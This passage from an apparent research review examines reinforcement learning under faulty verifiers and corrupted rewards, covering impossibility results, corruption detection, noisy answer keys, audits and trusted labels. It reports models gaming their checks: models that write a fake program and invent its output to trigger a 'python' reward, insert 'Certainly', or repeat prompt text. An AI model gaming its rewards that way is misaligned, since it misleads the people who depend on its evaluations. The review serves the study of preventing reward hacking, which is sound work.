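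If an adjustment makes wrong responses less likely in one version, it makes correct responses less likely in the version where right and wrong are swapped. So no rule based on the record can guarantee fewer errors and no loss of correct responses in both versions.

The swap changes only accepted responses, so these limits remain even if everyone knows that the verifier never rejects a correct response.

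The limit on reducing errors also applies to penalties meant to prevent a model from exploiting its reward. For example, if a KL penalty holds the divergence from the starting model to 0.02, the share of all responses that are accepted errors can rise or fall from its starting value by at most 10 percentage points.

Moya and colleagues also simulated a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient and judged the same training runs under two swapped versions of correctness. They measured how often training reduced errors without harming correct responses. With the strongest penalty, this happened less than 25% of the time under the first version and never under the second. With no penalty, it happened 0% of the time under the first and 100% under the second. Changing the penalty changed which version showed this benefit, but the two never showed it at the same recorded time. Auditing a single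 accepted response would rule out one of the two versions.

### Knowledge that rules out some worlds

These theorems concern guarantees that must hold in every world consistent with the observations, so they don't imply that every monitor fails on every task. Suppose a program passes its tests by returning a stored answer for each one. It gets the same marks as a real solution, but a programmer who reads the code can see that it will fail on other inputs. This knowledge excludes the worlds in which such programs are correct. Moya and colleagues note that their proofs no longer apply once someone can exclude the indistinguishable worlds used in those proofs, although a guarantee would still require showing that suitable updates exist.

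A general preference for simple explanations may not rule out enough of the wrong ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) studies a related problem, in which a learner tries to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who eats cake every day may like cake and plan well, or may dislike it and plan badly. The paper proves that behavior alone can't separate a person's goals from their way of planning, and it concludes that adding a preference for simplicity isn't enough to separate them.

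More specific knowledge can solve the problem. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that true rewards change smoothly between similar states and that corrupt states break this pattern more than clean ones do. Under these assumptions, its algorithm can detect the corrupt states.

Suppose five states lie in a row, and the true reward can change by at most 0.1 between neighbors. The observed rewards are 0.5, 0.6, 1, 0.6 and 0.5. We can compare each state with the other four and add up how far each difference in reward exceeds the allowed change of 0.1 per step. The middle state exceeds the limit by 0.3 in every comparison, so its total is 1.2. Each of the others has a total of 0.3, all from its comparison with the middle state, so removing the middle state leaves no violations.

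The other rewards also limit the middle state's true reward to between 0.5 and 0.7. The middle state might still be the best of the five, so an agent that avoids it could lose up to 0.1 per step. That is much better than the no-free-lunch theorem allows, because the smoothness assumption excludes the mirror world. If the middle state's true reward is 0.6, the mirror world has true rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Its second and fourth states would be corrupt but would break the pattern no more than the clean states at the ends, which the assumption rules out.

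The method depends on having a suitable measure of distance between states. It can mistake a real spike in reward for corruption, as when only one combination opens a lock, so that combination earns a high reward and its neighbors earn nothing. It also misses smooth corruption. If the observed rewards rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 along the row but every true reward is 0.5, no pair of states breaks the limit.

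*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. If similar responses have similar true rewards, a very sharp peak in the observed reward must contain an error. The method penalizes large reward gradients to steer training away from such peaks. In one experiment, a small model learned school mathematics with another language model grading its answers. Without the penalty, the gradient grew sharply as the true reward collapsed. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse.

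This doesn't contradict the result of Moya and colleagues, who place no smoothness condition on correctness. In one of their simulations, accepted errors kept growing under a gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance between responses is hard to define for language models, and that they haven't shown their method avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong. In the extreme case where a verifier accepts every response, the reward has no gradient and the penalty has no effect.

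## Language models trained on persistent and systematic verifier errors

Moya and colleagues found that a verifier that kept accepting the same wrong answers made a model worse, but they had first taught the model to give those answers. Other experiments in 2026 left models to find a verifier's recurring errors themselves, and the results ranged from no measurable loss to complete collapse. Much depends on whether the same error applies across questions. A model can learn to exploit a verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain word, because that mistake occurs on every question, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key affects only one.

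### Keywords and near misses

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add one chosen error to a perfect verifier and still measure true accuracy. The models trained for 500 steps and saw each problem only once. The table shows the percentage of new problems they solved on a single attempt. They solved 21% and 16% before training, with the same random sampling as in training.

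| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

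Rejecting a common format did little lasting harm. The models dropped that format and kept learning, because correct answers in other formats still earned a reward. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a perfect verifier. But a model can't work around false negatives if the verifier rejects every answer on some topic, because it then gets no useful signal about that topic.

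Recurring false positives did far more damage. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost nothing left to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the models put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic and earned full reward whether or not the answer was correct. When the verifier rewarded "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program, made up its output and submitted that number.

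Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds and when they trained a much larger model, OLMo3-32B. But a lower error rate didn't always mean less damage. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, so it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The models still ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to miss in the rewarded direction.

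Some false positives were nearly harmless. Verifiers that accepted any answer of a certain length mostly delayed learning, because the models had trouble producing answers of that length. The models stopped exploiting "python" when it earned the reward only half the time. Correct answers always earned the reward, so a model that could produce them reliably gained nothing from a keyword that often failed. A third model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" and so learned normally.

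### Conditional advantage

To explain why keywords differ so much, Egashira and colleagues measure whether the answers that contain a phrase tend to be correct. They calculate the advantage that a perfect verifier would give each answer, then average it over the answers with the phrase:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × the sum of A*(y) over all answers y in S_t,

where S_t is the set of answers containing phrase t, and A*(y) is an answer's advantage under perfect marks. They call C(t) the conditional advantage. Suppose one of four answers to a question is correct. Its advantage is 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase that occurs in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a phrase that occurs only in wrong answers has −0.58.

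They then trained OLMo3-7B once with each of 51 three-word phrases as the keyword. These four runs show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

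Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. The model wrote "to the result" whenever it added a number. This did not make its arithmetic worse, but the model stopped improving once every answer earned the reward. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

"Let me verify" had almost the same negative value but did no damage because it was rarer. About 16% of the model's answers were correct at the start, and these earned the same reward as answers containing the phrase. In the simplest example from Moya and colleagues, the more common of two accepted responses grows faster. Correct answers may likewise crowd out a rare phrase that conflicts with them but help spread one that often occurs in them.

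Models also find triggers in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted generic openings of an argument. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. All ten runs used the same judge, so its initial error rate can't explain why only half failed.

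### Test suites with gaps

Real test suites often have gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts to repair real software, taken from the training data of a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the repair passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case the bug report describes.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how such gaps affect training. He trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a stricter set of about 105. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the rule that a loss below 1.5 percentage points would count as acceptable.

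On 292 new tasks graded by the stricter tests, the model trained on those tests scored 0.20 points higher than the other version. The 90% interval, from −0.42 to 0.74, is well inside the limit. However, both versions improved by only about two points on the new tasks, which left little room for a large difference. A loss of 0.74 points would still be about a third of that improvement.

The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the stricter tests or disagreements about what the task required. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the stricter ones, so training reinforced only suspect programs in those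 groups.

But the models didn't learn to exploit these gaps more often. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang compared these failing programs with programs from the untrained models and found the same characteristic wrong outputs for 9 of the 11 most persistent faults. He concludes that the tests selected mistakes the models were already making. Finding a wrong program that passes one task's tests usually doesn't help a model find one that passes another's, whereas a keyword works on every question.

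Zhang also ran two of the models for 800 steps and again found no growth in the share of false positives. This is good evidence for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, but for Llama-3.2-1B the test would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run.

### Wrong entries in the answer key

For math problems, the verifier usually compares an answer with a stored reference. If the reference is wrong, then each time the question comes up, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts any answer that matches the wrong reference.

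Earlier work had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong references scored within five points of one trained on correct references. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong references and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and some answers differed from the correct reference only in format. They used stronger language models to list all the valid answers to each question and compare them with the supposedly wrong one, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

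They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems for three passes. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of mathematics problems than the same model trained on correct references, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong references were answers that the same model had given before training, so it matched them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct references. Zhu and Kang argue that training reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make. When they gave each model several attempts per problem, the one trained on wrong references solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

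Changing the training algorithm didn't help. With half the reference answers wrong, five alternatives to GRPO still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. One of them was the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which received the exact noise rate. That correction assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on every question, but here the verifier is right about some questions and always wrong about others.

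Zhu and Kang found similar drops in performance from real human errors. They took 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions about databases with queries meant to answer them, and corrected 372. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original or the corrected version for ten passes. On a corrected test set, models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected one.

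### Wrong answers the model never gives

A classifier is penalized whenever it disagrees with a wrong label, but in reinforcement learning a wrong reference answer leads to a reward only if the model produces it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, therefore call a wrong reference active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. Training on an active reference makes the wrong answer more likely. If the reference is inactive, every answer gets zero reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

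In practice this is a matter of degree. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains it about 8% of the time. But when it appears once, its advantage is 2.6, so even a rare match strongly reinforces that answer.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over six sets of test problems. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

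| Share of references that are wrong | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The active references in this experiment are a harsher condition than an ordinary answer key containing wrong answers. The program replaced the correct reference with a wrong answer the model had just given, so the reference changed as the model's answers changed. A fixed wrong reference can become inactive, because it no longer rewards any answer if the model stops giving the one it matches.

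More data helped in both cases. With 4,000 problems and half the references wrong, accuracy rose to 40.5% for inactive references and 37.8% for active ones. Each set of 4,000 contains 2,000 correct references, compared with 400 in each smaller set.

A model can improve even when many references are wrong. Learning to solve one problem can help with another whose reference is wrong, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Yang and colleagues found that, early in training, the model's most common answer became correct at a similar rate on questions with correct and wrong references. Later, its accuracy on the questions with wrong references fell behind. This resembles how neural networks learn a shared pattern before they memorize individual wrong labels.

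They give a condition for this help to outweigh the harm. Let ρ be the share of wrong references, and let G_c and G_n be the average strength of the push from correct and wrong ones. Let γ measure how much learning carries over between questions. If the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong reference, it tends to keep gaining on it as long as

ρ < γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

If both pushes are equally strong and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. For inactive references, G_n is zero, so the limit is 100%. The condition covers only the direction of learning in the early phase, not how much accuracy the model loses from having fewer useful questions.

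Yang and colleagues also use the early phase to repair references. If the model's most common answer to a question is stable and becoming more common, they replace the reference with that answer. With half the references wrong, this raised accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9% when the wrong references were inactive and from 35.5% to 41.9% when they were active. The method can't correct a mistake that the model makes increasingly often.

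Discarding examples with large losses, which often helps image classifiers, reduced accuracy to 18.1% with active references. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that all the answers to a question got the same mark, so the method kept questions the model could not learn from.

### Little loss at 30%

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. To corrupt a question's reference answer, they sampled 96 answers from the model and substituted the most common wrong one. The corrupted references stayed fixed, and the models typically went through the 2,048 questions about 15 times.

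When up to 30% of the references were wrong, accuracy stayed close to the result with clean references in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama models got clearly worse in those subjects at 50% or more, as did Qwen models on the graph puzzles.

The Qwen models' training reward fell as the share of wrong references rose, so they were failing to match many of those references. The Llama models' training reward on mathematics hardly changed, which suggests that they memorized wrong answers about as easily as correct ones. The Llama models' written reasoning also supported their final answers less often than the Qwen models' did.

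Rahman and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further, first on mathematical text and then on worked solutions with full reasoning. After this preparation, it improved at mathematics even when 70% of the references were wrong. The difference between the model families therefore seems to come at least partly from what the models had learned beforehand.

### What J misses

The keyword verifiers accept every correct answer, so their Youden's J is one minus the share of wrong answers they accept, which can't be negative. The law of motion for redrawn errors therefore never predicts a decline in accuracy. But after training with the "python" verifier, Qwen solved 0.6% of problems.

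As in the experiment by Moya and colleagues, J changes as the model learns. For the keyword verifier, J starts close to 1 because few answers contain "python" at first, then falls toward zero as the keyword spreads. For the verifier that rejects English, J starts near zero and rises once the model finds a way around the rule. Judging the two by their initial J would therefore make the verifier that destroyed the model look far better than the one that only delayed it.

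Measuring J throughout training would detect these changes, but it wouldn't identify which wrong answers the verifier accepts. "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common before training, so J began at roughly 0.9 with either as the keyword. The final true reward was 0.68 with "to the result" and 0.02 with "reason step by".

An average J can also hide differences between questions. Suppose half the references are wrong, all questions are equally hard, and 20% of the wrong answers to each question with a wrong reference match that reference. Overall, the verifier then accepts 50% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.4. But J is 1 on the questions with correct references and −0.2 on the rest. The model learns right answers to the questions with correct references and wrong answers to the others, except where learning carries over between the two groups.

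The law also fails when every reference answer is wrong. J is then negative, so accuracy should fall during training, but the single-attempt accuracy of Zhu and Kang's model rose slightly. The model had probably learned to format its answers correctly, since rewarding format alone improved accuracy at least as much.

Real verifiers have uneven error rates too. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) points out that an exact-match checker may reject more correct answers in one language than in another, in which case J differs by language and no single correction fits them all. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so its J for the strong model is at most 0.17.

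Errors on answers to the same question also tend to occur together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) suggests that these shared errors may affect training mainly by giving every answer in a group the same mark, which leaves the model nothing to learn from that group. Overall error rates don't show how often this happens. J still describes Zhang's results fairly well, since his tests had a positive J and the false positives didn't spread. But under the law, wrong programs should gradually disappear, and their share fell in only one of his three models.

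### Where the studies disagree

The experiments with wrong references and weak tests differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Recurring error | Model size | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Gaps in real tests | 1–1.5 billion | 250 tasks, 400 steps | Loss of 0.20 points |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | The model's own wrong answers | 7 billion | 12,769 problems, 3 passes | Loss of 8.5–10 points at 100% wrong |
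| Zhu and Kang, databases | Human mistakes | 32–685 billion | 600 questions, 10 passes | Loss of 5.7–12.1 points at 62% wrong |
| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most common wrong answers | 1.5–8 billion | 2,048 questions, about 15 passes | Little loss up to 30% wrong in most settings |
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong answers, active or inactive | 4 billion | 800 problems | Collapse at 90% wrong if active |

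The two studies disagree partly about what counts as a loss. Rahman and colleagues stress that Qwen keeps its gains over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang compare it with a model trained on clean data. In one of Rahman and colleagues' clean runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on a standard mathematics test, so a model that lost nine of those points would still have most of its gain. At low noise the studies may hardly disagree, since Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise could also be called "close" to the clean result.

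Some of the references that Rahman and colleagues counted as wrong may also be correct. They used their own verifier to decide which answers were wrong, and the same practice had let correct answers into the earlier data. If 16.4% of these references were correct, as in the earlier data, a nominal noise rate of 30% would be 25%, and 70% would be 59%. The models would then be somewhat less tolerant of noise than they look, but Qwen would still have kept its gains with more than half the references wrong.

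Training length doesn't explain the difference either. Rahman and colleagues' models were trained on each wrong reference about five times as often as Zhu and Kang's were, and apparently lost less. Length probably matters more when a model has to discover an exploit. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, one model converged on empty answers within about 170 steps, while another's reward diverged from its true accuracy only near step 450, so a 400-step run would have missed the second failure.

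The effect of model size is unclear. In the database experiment, the largest models lost the most relative to the share of wrong references, but nobody trained small models on the same data. Human mistakes may also share patterns, such as a common misreading of an ambiguous question. A model could learn such a pattern and apply it to new questions, which it can't do with unrelated wrong answers. Zhu and Kang didn't test for this. Zhang's result covers only small models on short tasks, and a larger model might find exploits that the small ones missed.

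Differences between model families are better explained, though only partly. Gupta and Joshi note that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, a Llama model's accuracy collapsed, while their Qwen model lost little even at 40%. J was positive for both. Rahman and colleagues' finding that Llama memorizes wrong answers more easily fits this result, but it doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed when, with J positive, the errors should only have slowed learning.

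Some results remain puzzling. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, making 10% of the references active instead of inactive lowered the score by 6.3 points, but going from 10% to 70% active lowered it by only another 3.2. Training on 4,000 problems with half the references inactive gave a lower score than training on 800 problems with 10% inactive, although the larger set had nearly three times as many correct references. If inactive references only wasted questions, enough training on the larger set should have done at least as well. Differences in training length or chance variation between runs might explain this.

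Zhu and Kang also trained a model with random numbers as references. The model's answers could seldom match these numbers, so they should have had little effect on training, yet its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Accidental matches may be responsible. When only one answer in a group of 16 matches, training strongly reinforces it, so a few lucky guesses could have made the model more likely to guess. No experiment has yet separated this effect from the others.

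## What extra evidence restores learning

When two possible truths produce the same data, as in most of the impossibility results so far, new evidence helps only if it would differ between them. A trusted check of one suspicious parcel notice would tell them apart, because the notice is spam under one truth and legitimate under the other. Training for longer on the existing labels doesn't show which ones are wrong.

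### Learning about a reward from another state

The robot in the shower gets evidence about the shower's reward only while it stands there, where its sensor is faulty. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can also learn about the rewards of other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. At each step, the agent receives the name of a randomly chosen state and the reward that state appears to have from the agent's current state, or a blank if the current state offers no evidence about it.

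The smallest example has two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of the two states is corrupt.

| Feedback | Evidence in A | Evidence in B | Possible true rewards of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A is 0 | B is 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | A is 0, B is 1 | A is 0, B is 1 | 0 and 1 |

With ordinary feedback, either observation could be the false one, so the agent can exclude only the case where both are false. With decoupled feedback, the two states provide the same evidence about both rewards, so that evidence could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

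Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. If q is 2 and the agent observes the reward from five states, at least three of the observations are correct. With only four, two false observations could tie with two true ones.

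If every state meets this condition and the agent can travel between all of them, it learns the whole reward function in a finite expected time. The agent that maximizes expected true reward could lose 0.99 per step under ordinary feedback, but here its average regret falls to zero. The proof uses a random walk to explore, and its time bound grows exponentially with the distance between states, so it shows that the evidence is sufficient but not that the agent can collect it quickly.

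The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about. A short circuit in the shower fits this assumption, but a supervisor who wrongly believes that robots should shower violates it, because he would give the same false answer in every room. Taking a majority vote over his answers from a hundred rooms would not correct the mistake.

Everitt and colleagues consider several sources of such evidence. A supervisor can evaluate situations while the robot is in the laboratory, which serves as the safe state. Stories about how people behave are available in many places and can describe almost any situation. Watching a person act is less reliable, because her actions mostly provide evidence about states she can reach soon. In one example, a robot always misreads her action in one state as a wish to stay there, and it stays for good because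 no evidence from elsewhere contradicts this. Stories can also fail if the agent finds a state where it receives only stories that praise it. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend combining sources, although they didn't test any of them in experiments.

### A small set of trusted labels

A company that cannot afford careful labels for all its mail can usually afford them for a small part. Even a few can help it tell whether the annotator made errors or the task was ambiguous, which it could not learn from any number of noisy labels. Among 100 messages that the annotator marked as spam 45% of the time, experts will find about 70 spam messages if she made errors, but about 45 if her labels were clean and the task was ambiguous.

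The company can use trusted labels to estimate the transition matrix. It takes messages that experts have identified as spam and counts how many the annotator missed. If she misses 40%, an estimate from 100 spam messages will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 2,500 by about 1 point. A task with many classes needs enough trusted examples of each. The matrix can't represent errors that depend on the individual message.

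Other methods use the trusted set to decide how to train on each noisy example. Some take a trial training step on the noisy data, check whether it reduced the network's loss on the trusted examples, and give more weight to the noisy examples that helped. Meta label correction instead uses the result of the trial step to train a second network, which proposes a new label for each noisy example.

These trials require a lot of computation because the program has to calculate how a small change in the weights or labels would affect the trusted loss after training. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, show that a less demanding calculation can lower accuracy. When they tested one on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the loss on the trusted examples became small, but accuracy on new images was clearly lower than with the more demanding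 method. The main network had overfitted the trusted examples. The correction network, which now learned only from noisy data, had also become much worse at correcting labels.

Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, train the correction network separately:

1. The main network learns to predict both the corrected labels and the original noisy ones.
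2. It predicts what noisy label each trusted image would have received, which gives a pair of noisy and clean labels for that image.
3. A small correction network learns from these pairs, and from the main network's description of each image, to turn noisy labels into clean ones.
4. The program corrects the noisy dataset and blends the result with earlier corrections and the original labels. It chooses the blend that works best on a fifth of the trusted images, which it has held out for this purpose.
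5. The main network continues training on the blended labels, and the cycle repeats.

Lin and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 trusted images and 45,000 noisy ones. The table shows accuracy at the end of training with a noise level of 40%.

| Method | Use of trusted labels | Evenly spread errors | Errors toward a similar class | Errors that depend on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
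| Ordinary training | None | 71.3% | 79.9% | 54.5% |
| FasTEN | Estimates the matrix | 77.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% |
| MW-Net | Reweights examples | 72.6% | 87.2% | 66.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | Corrects labels | 88.7% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

The benefit is clearest when most labels in a class are wrong. Lin and colleagues changed labels to a similar class with probability 60%, which made a wrong label the most common one in the affected classes. Ordinary training ended at 70.2% accuracy and their method at 93.0%. But their main comparison omits a network trained on the 5,000 trusted images alone, so it doesn't show how much the noisy images contributed.

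The value of more trusted labels depends on the task. On CIFAR-100 with 40% image-dependent noise, reducing the trusted set from 5,000 images to 1,000, or ten per class, lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 55.4%. On the Clothing1M shopping photographs, the method reached 78.2% accuracy with a tenth of the available trusted labels, 79.9% with half and 80.2% with all of them. Ordinary training reached 69.2%. The method took about 0.55 hours per pass through the data, while two methods that rely on trial steps took at least 3 hours.

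A trusted set can miss the errors that do the most damage. If parcel notices make up 2% of the mail, a random sample of 100 messages will contain about two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The company can reduce this risk by sampling more of the unusual kinds of mail, if it knows which kinds to look for. The trusted labels can also be wrong. If the experts follow the same misleading guideline as the annotators, they will make the same systematic errors, and the correction network will learn to leave those errors in place.

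### Audits during training

A language model's responses change during training, so a trusted set collected at the start may contain none of the errors that a verifier later accepts. Audits avoid this problem by checking responses as the model produces them. Moya and colleagues use audits to get around their impossibility result, which covers only methods that rely on the verifier's marks.

Training a model against the accepted errors that audits find can also make correct responses less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising the first makes correct responses and accepted errors more likely, each at a rate of 0.5. Raising the second makes errors more likely at a rate of 0.3 and correct responses less likely at the same rate. Training directly against the errors lowers both parameters. Correct responses then become less likely overall,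 because lowering the first parameter reduces them more than lowering the second increases them.

Moya and colleagues' projected audit correction would lower only the second parameter. In general, it removes the part of the push along the reward gradient, so the correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment. Because the verifier never rejects a correct response, any reduction in the growth of accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in the growth of correct responses.

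The correction also has to be strong enough to overcome the verifier's reward for errors. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate, h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, and h⊥ the part of h at right angles to g. With a correction of strength λ, accepted errors become less likely and correct responses more likely when

λ‖h⊥‖² > h·g.

In the example, g is (1, 0) and h is (0.5, 0.3), so the condition is 0.09λ > 0.5, or λ above about 5.6. At λ = 6, the probability of an accepted error falls at a rate of 0.04, and the probability of a correct response rises at 1.04. Without the projection, a correction of the same strength would make both probabilities fall, at 1.54 for an accepted error and 0.46 for a correct response. If h has no component perpendicular to g, the projected correction has no effect.

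This guarantee requires accurate audits that cover every accepted error the model produces. Covering only some errors can also work if moving the model away from them reduces the others too. A trainer can audit a random quarter of accepted responses and multiply the weight of each detected error by four. The estimated update direction is then correct on average, though a single update may still go the wrong way.

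Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the task with the 12-digit answer, where ordinary GRPO had reduced the share of correct responses from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the correction and an audit of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct after the same 20 rounds. Auditing about a quarter of accepted responses gave 95.2%, using an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293.

The result with fewer audits is more informative, because when a verifier never rejects a correct response, auditing every response it accepts reveals whether each response, accepted or rejected, is correct. The projection mainly sped up learning. After five rounds, 85.0% of responses were correct with it and 65.6% without it, but final accuracy was slightly higher without it, at 98.4%. The task was also favorable because the model could already solve it some of the time and a program could audit each answer exactly.

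Audits of real work cost more and can be wrong. A person who checked only the last two digits, as the verifier did, would approve every copied hint, so the model would keep learning to copy. The guarantee also does not cover responses that have no chance of being audited. In simulations with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues fixed in advance which responses they would audit. Accepted errors remained common when the audited share of responses was small and nearly disappeared when it was large.

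### Giving the agent a verified record

In the methods above, the training program uses the evidence. An agent could also receive the evidence and judge for itself whether to trust its rewards. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models can do this.

In his game, a player chooses between two options, one of which pays a point. A source reports the result of each round, accurately for the first four rounds. After that, the reports may reverse, either because the options have swapped values or because the source has begun to report the opposite of every result. Both explanations produce the same reports. Both changes may also happen together, and then the reports look as if nothing changed.

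Nik Khah then added one verified record, which gives the actual result of a later round beside the reported one. A source that starts lying in this game lies in every later round, so this one comparison is enough to tell whether the source is honest. He asked three models whether the source was honest, using 64 versions of the game in four wordings. The table shows how often they were right.

| Model | Honest source, no swap | Honest source, values swapped | Lying source |
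|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 76% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74% | 52% | 99.6% |

The models almost always recognized a lying source, but they often accused an honest one of lying. Qwen2.5-72B accused honest sources 38% of the time even when nothing had changed and the record matched the report. It was right every time when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the prompt. The figures for swapped values are weaker evidence, since Qwen2.5-72B and Llama sometimes failed in those cases even when the prompt stated the answer. Under a strict reading of Nik Khah's preregistered rules, both of Llama's figures for honest sources are also doubtful.

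Irrelevant details affected the verdicts on honest sources. The Qwen models were 24 to 35 points less accurate when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. Llama was 21 to 32 points less accurate when the later of the two answer letters stood for "honest". Neither detail changed accuracy on lying sources by more than about 3 points.

False positives matter most when most sources are honest. Suppose one source in ten lies, and a model flags every liar but also flags 38% of honest sources. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged sources would be liars. An agent that acted on these flags would often reverse correct rewards.

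However, the models usually did not act on their verdicts. Nik Khah separately asked them which of two new options gave a reward, when a lying source's report pointed to the wrong one. In games where they had correctly identified the source as lying, the Qwen models chose the right option only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama did so 37% to 44% of the time. When the prompt stated what had happened, the models answered this question correctly about 99% of the time.

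All three models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Newer models that reason first may do much better. The experiment still distinguishes having enough evidence from using it correctly, a distinction missing from Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the agent reasons perfectly.

The game also makes verification unusually easy. If a source lied in a random 10% of rounds, a single check would have a 90% chance of missing the lies, and it would take 29 checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The checks must use a record that the source cannot influence.

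### Limiting the pursuit of observed reward

When none of this evidence is available, an agent can still reduce its worst-case loss by maximising observed reward less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues study one way to do this, called quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor introduced. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least a threshold δ, and stays there. The agent doesn't learn which states are corrupt, but an adversary can no longer ruin the outcome by corrupting only the state with the highest observed reward.

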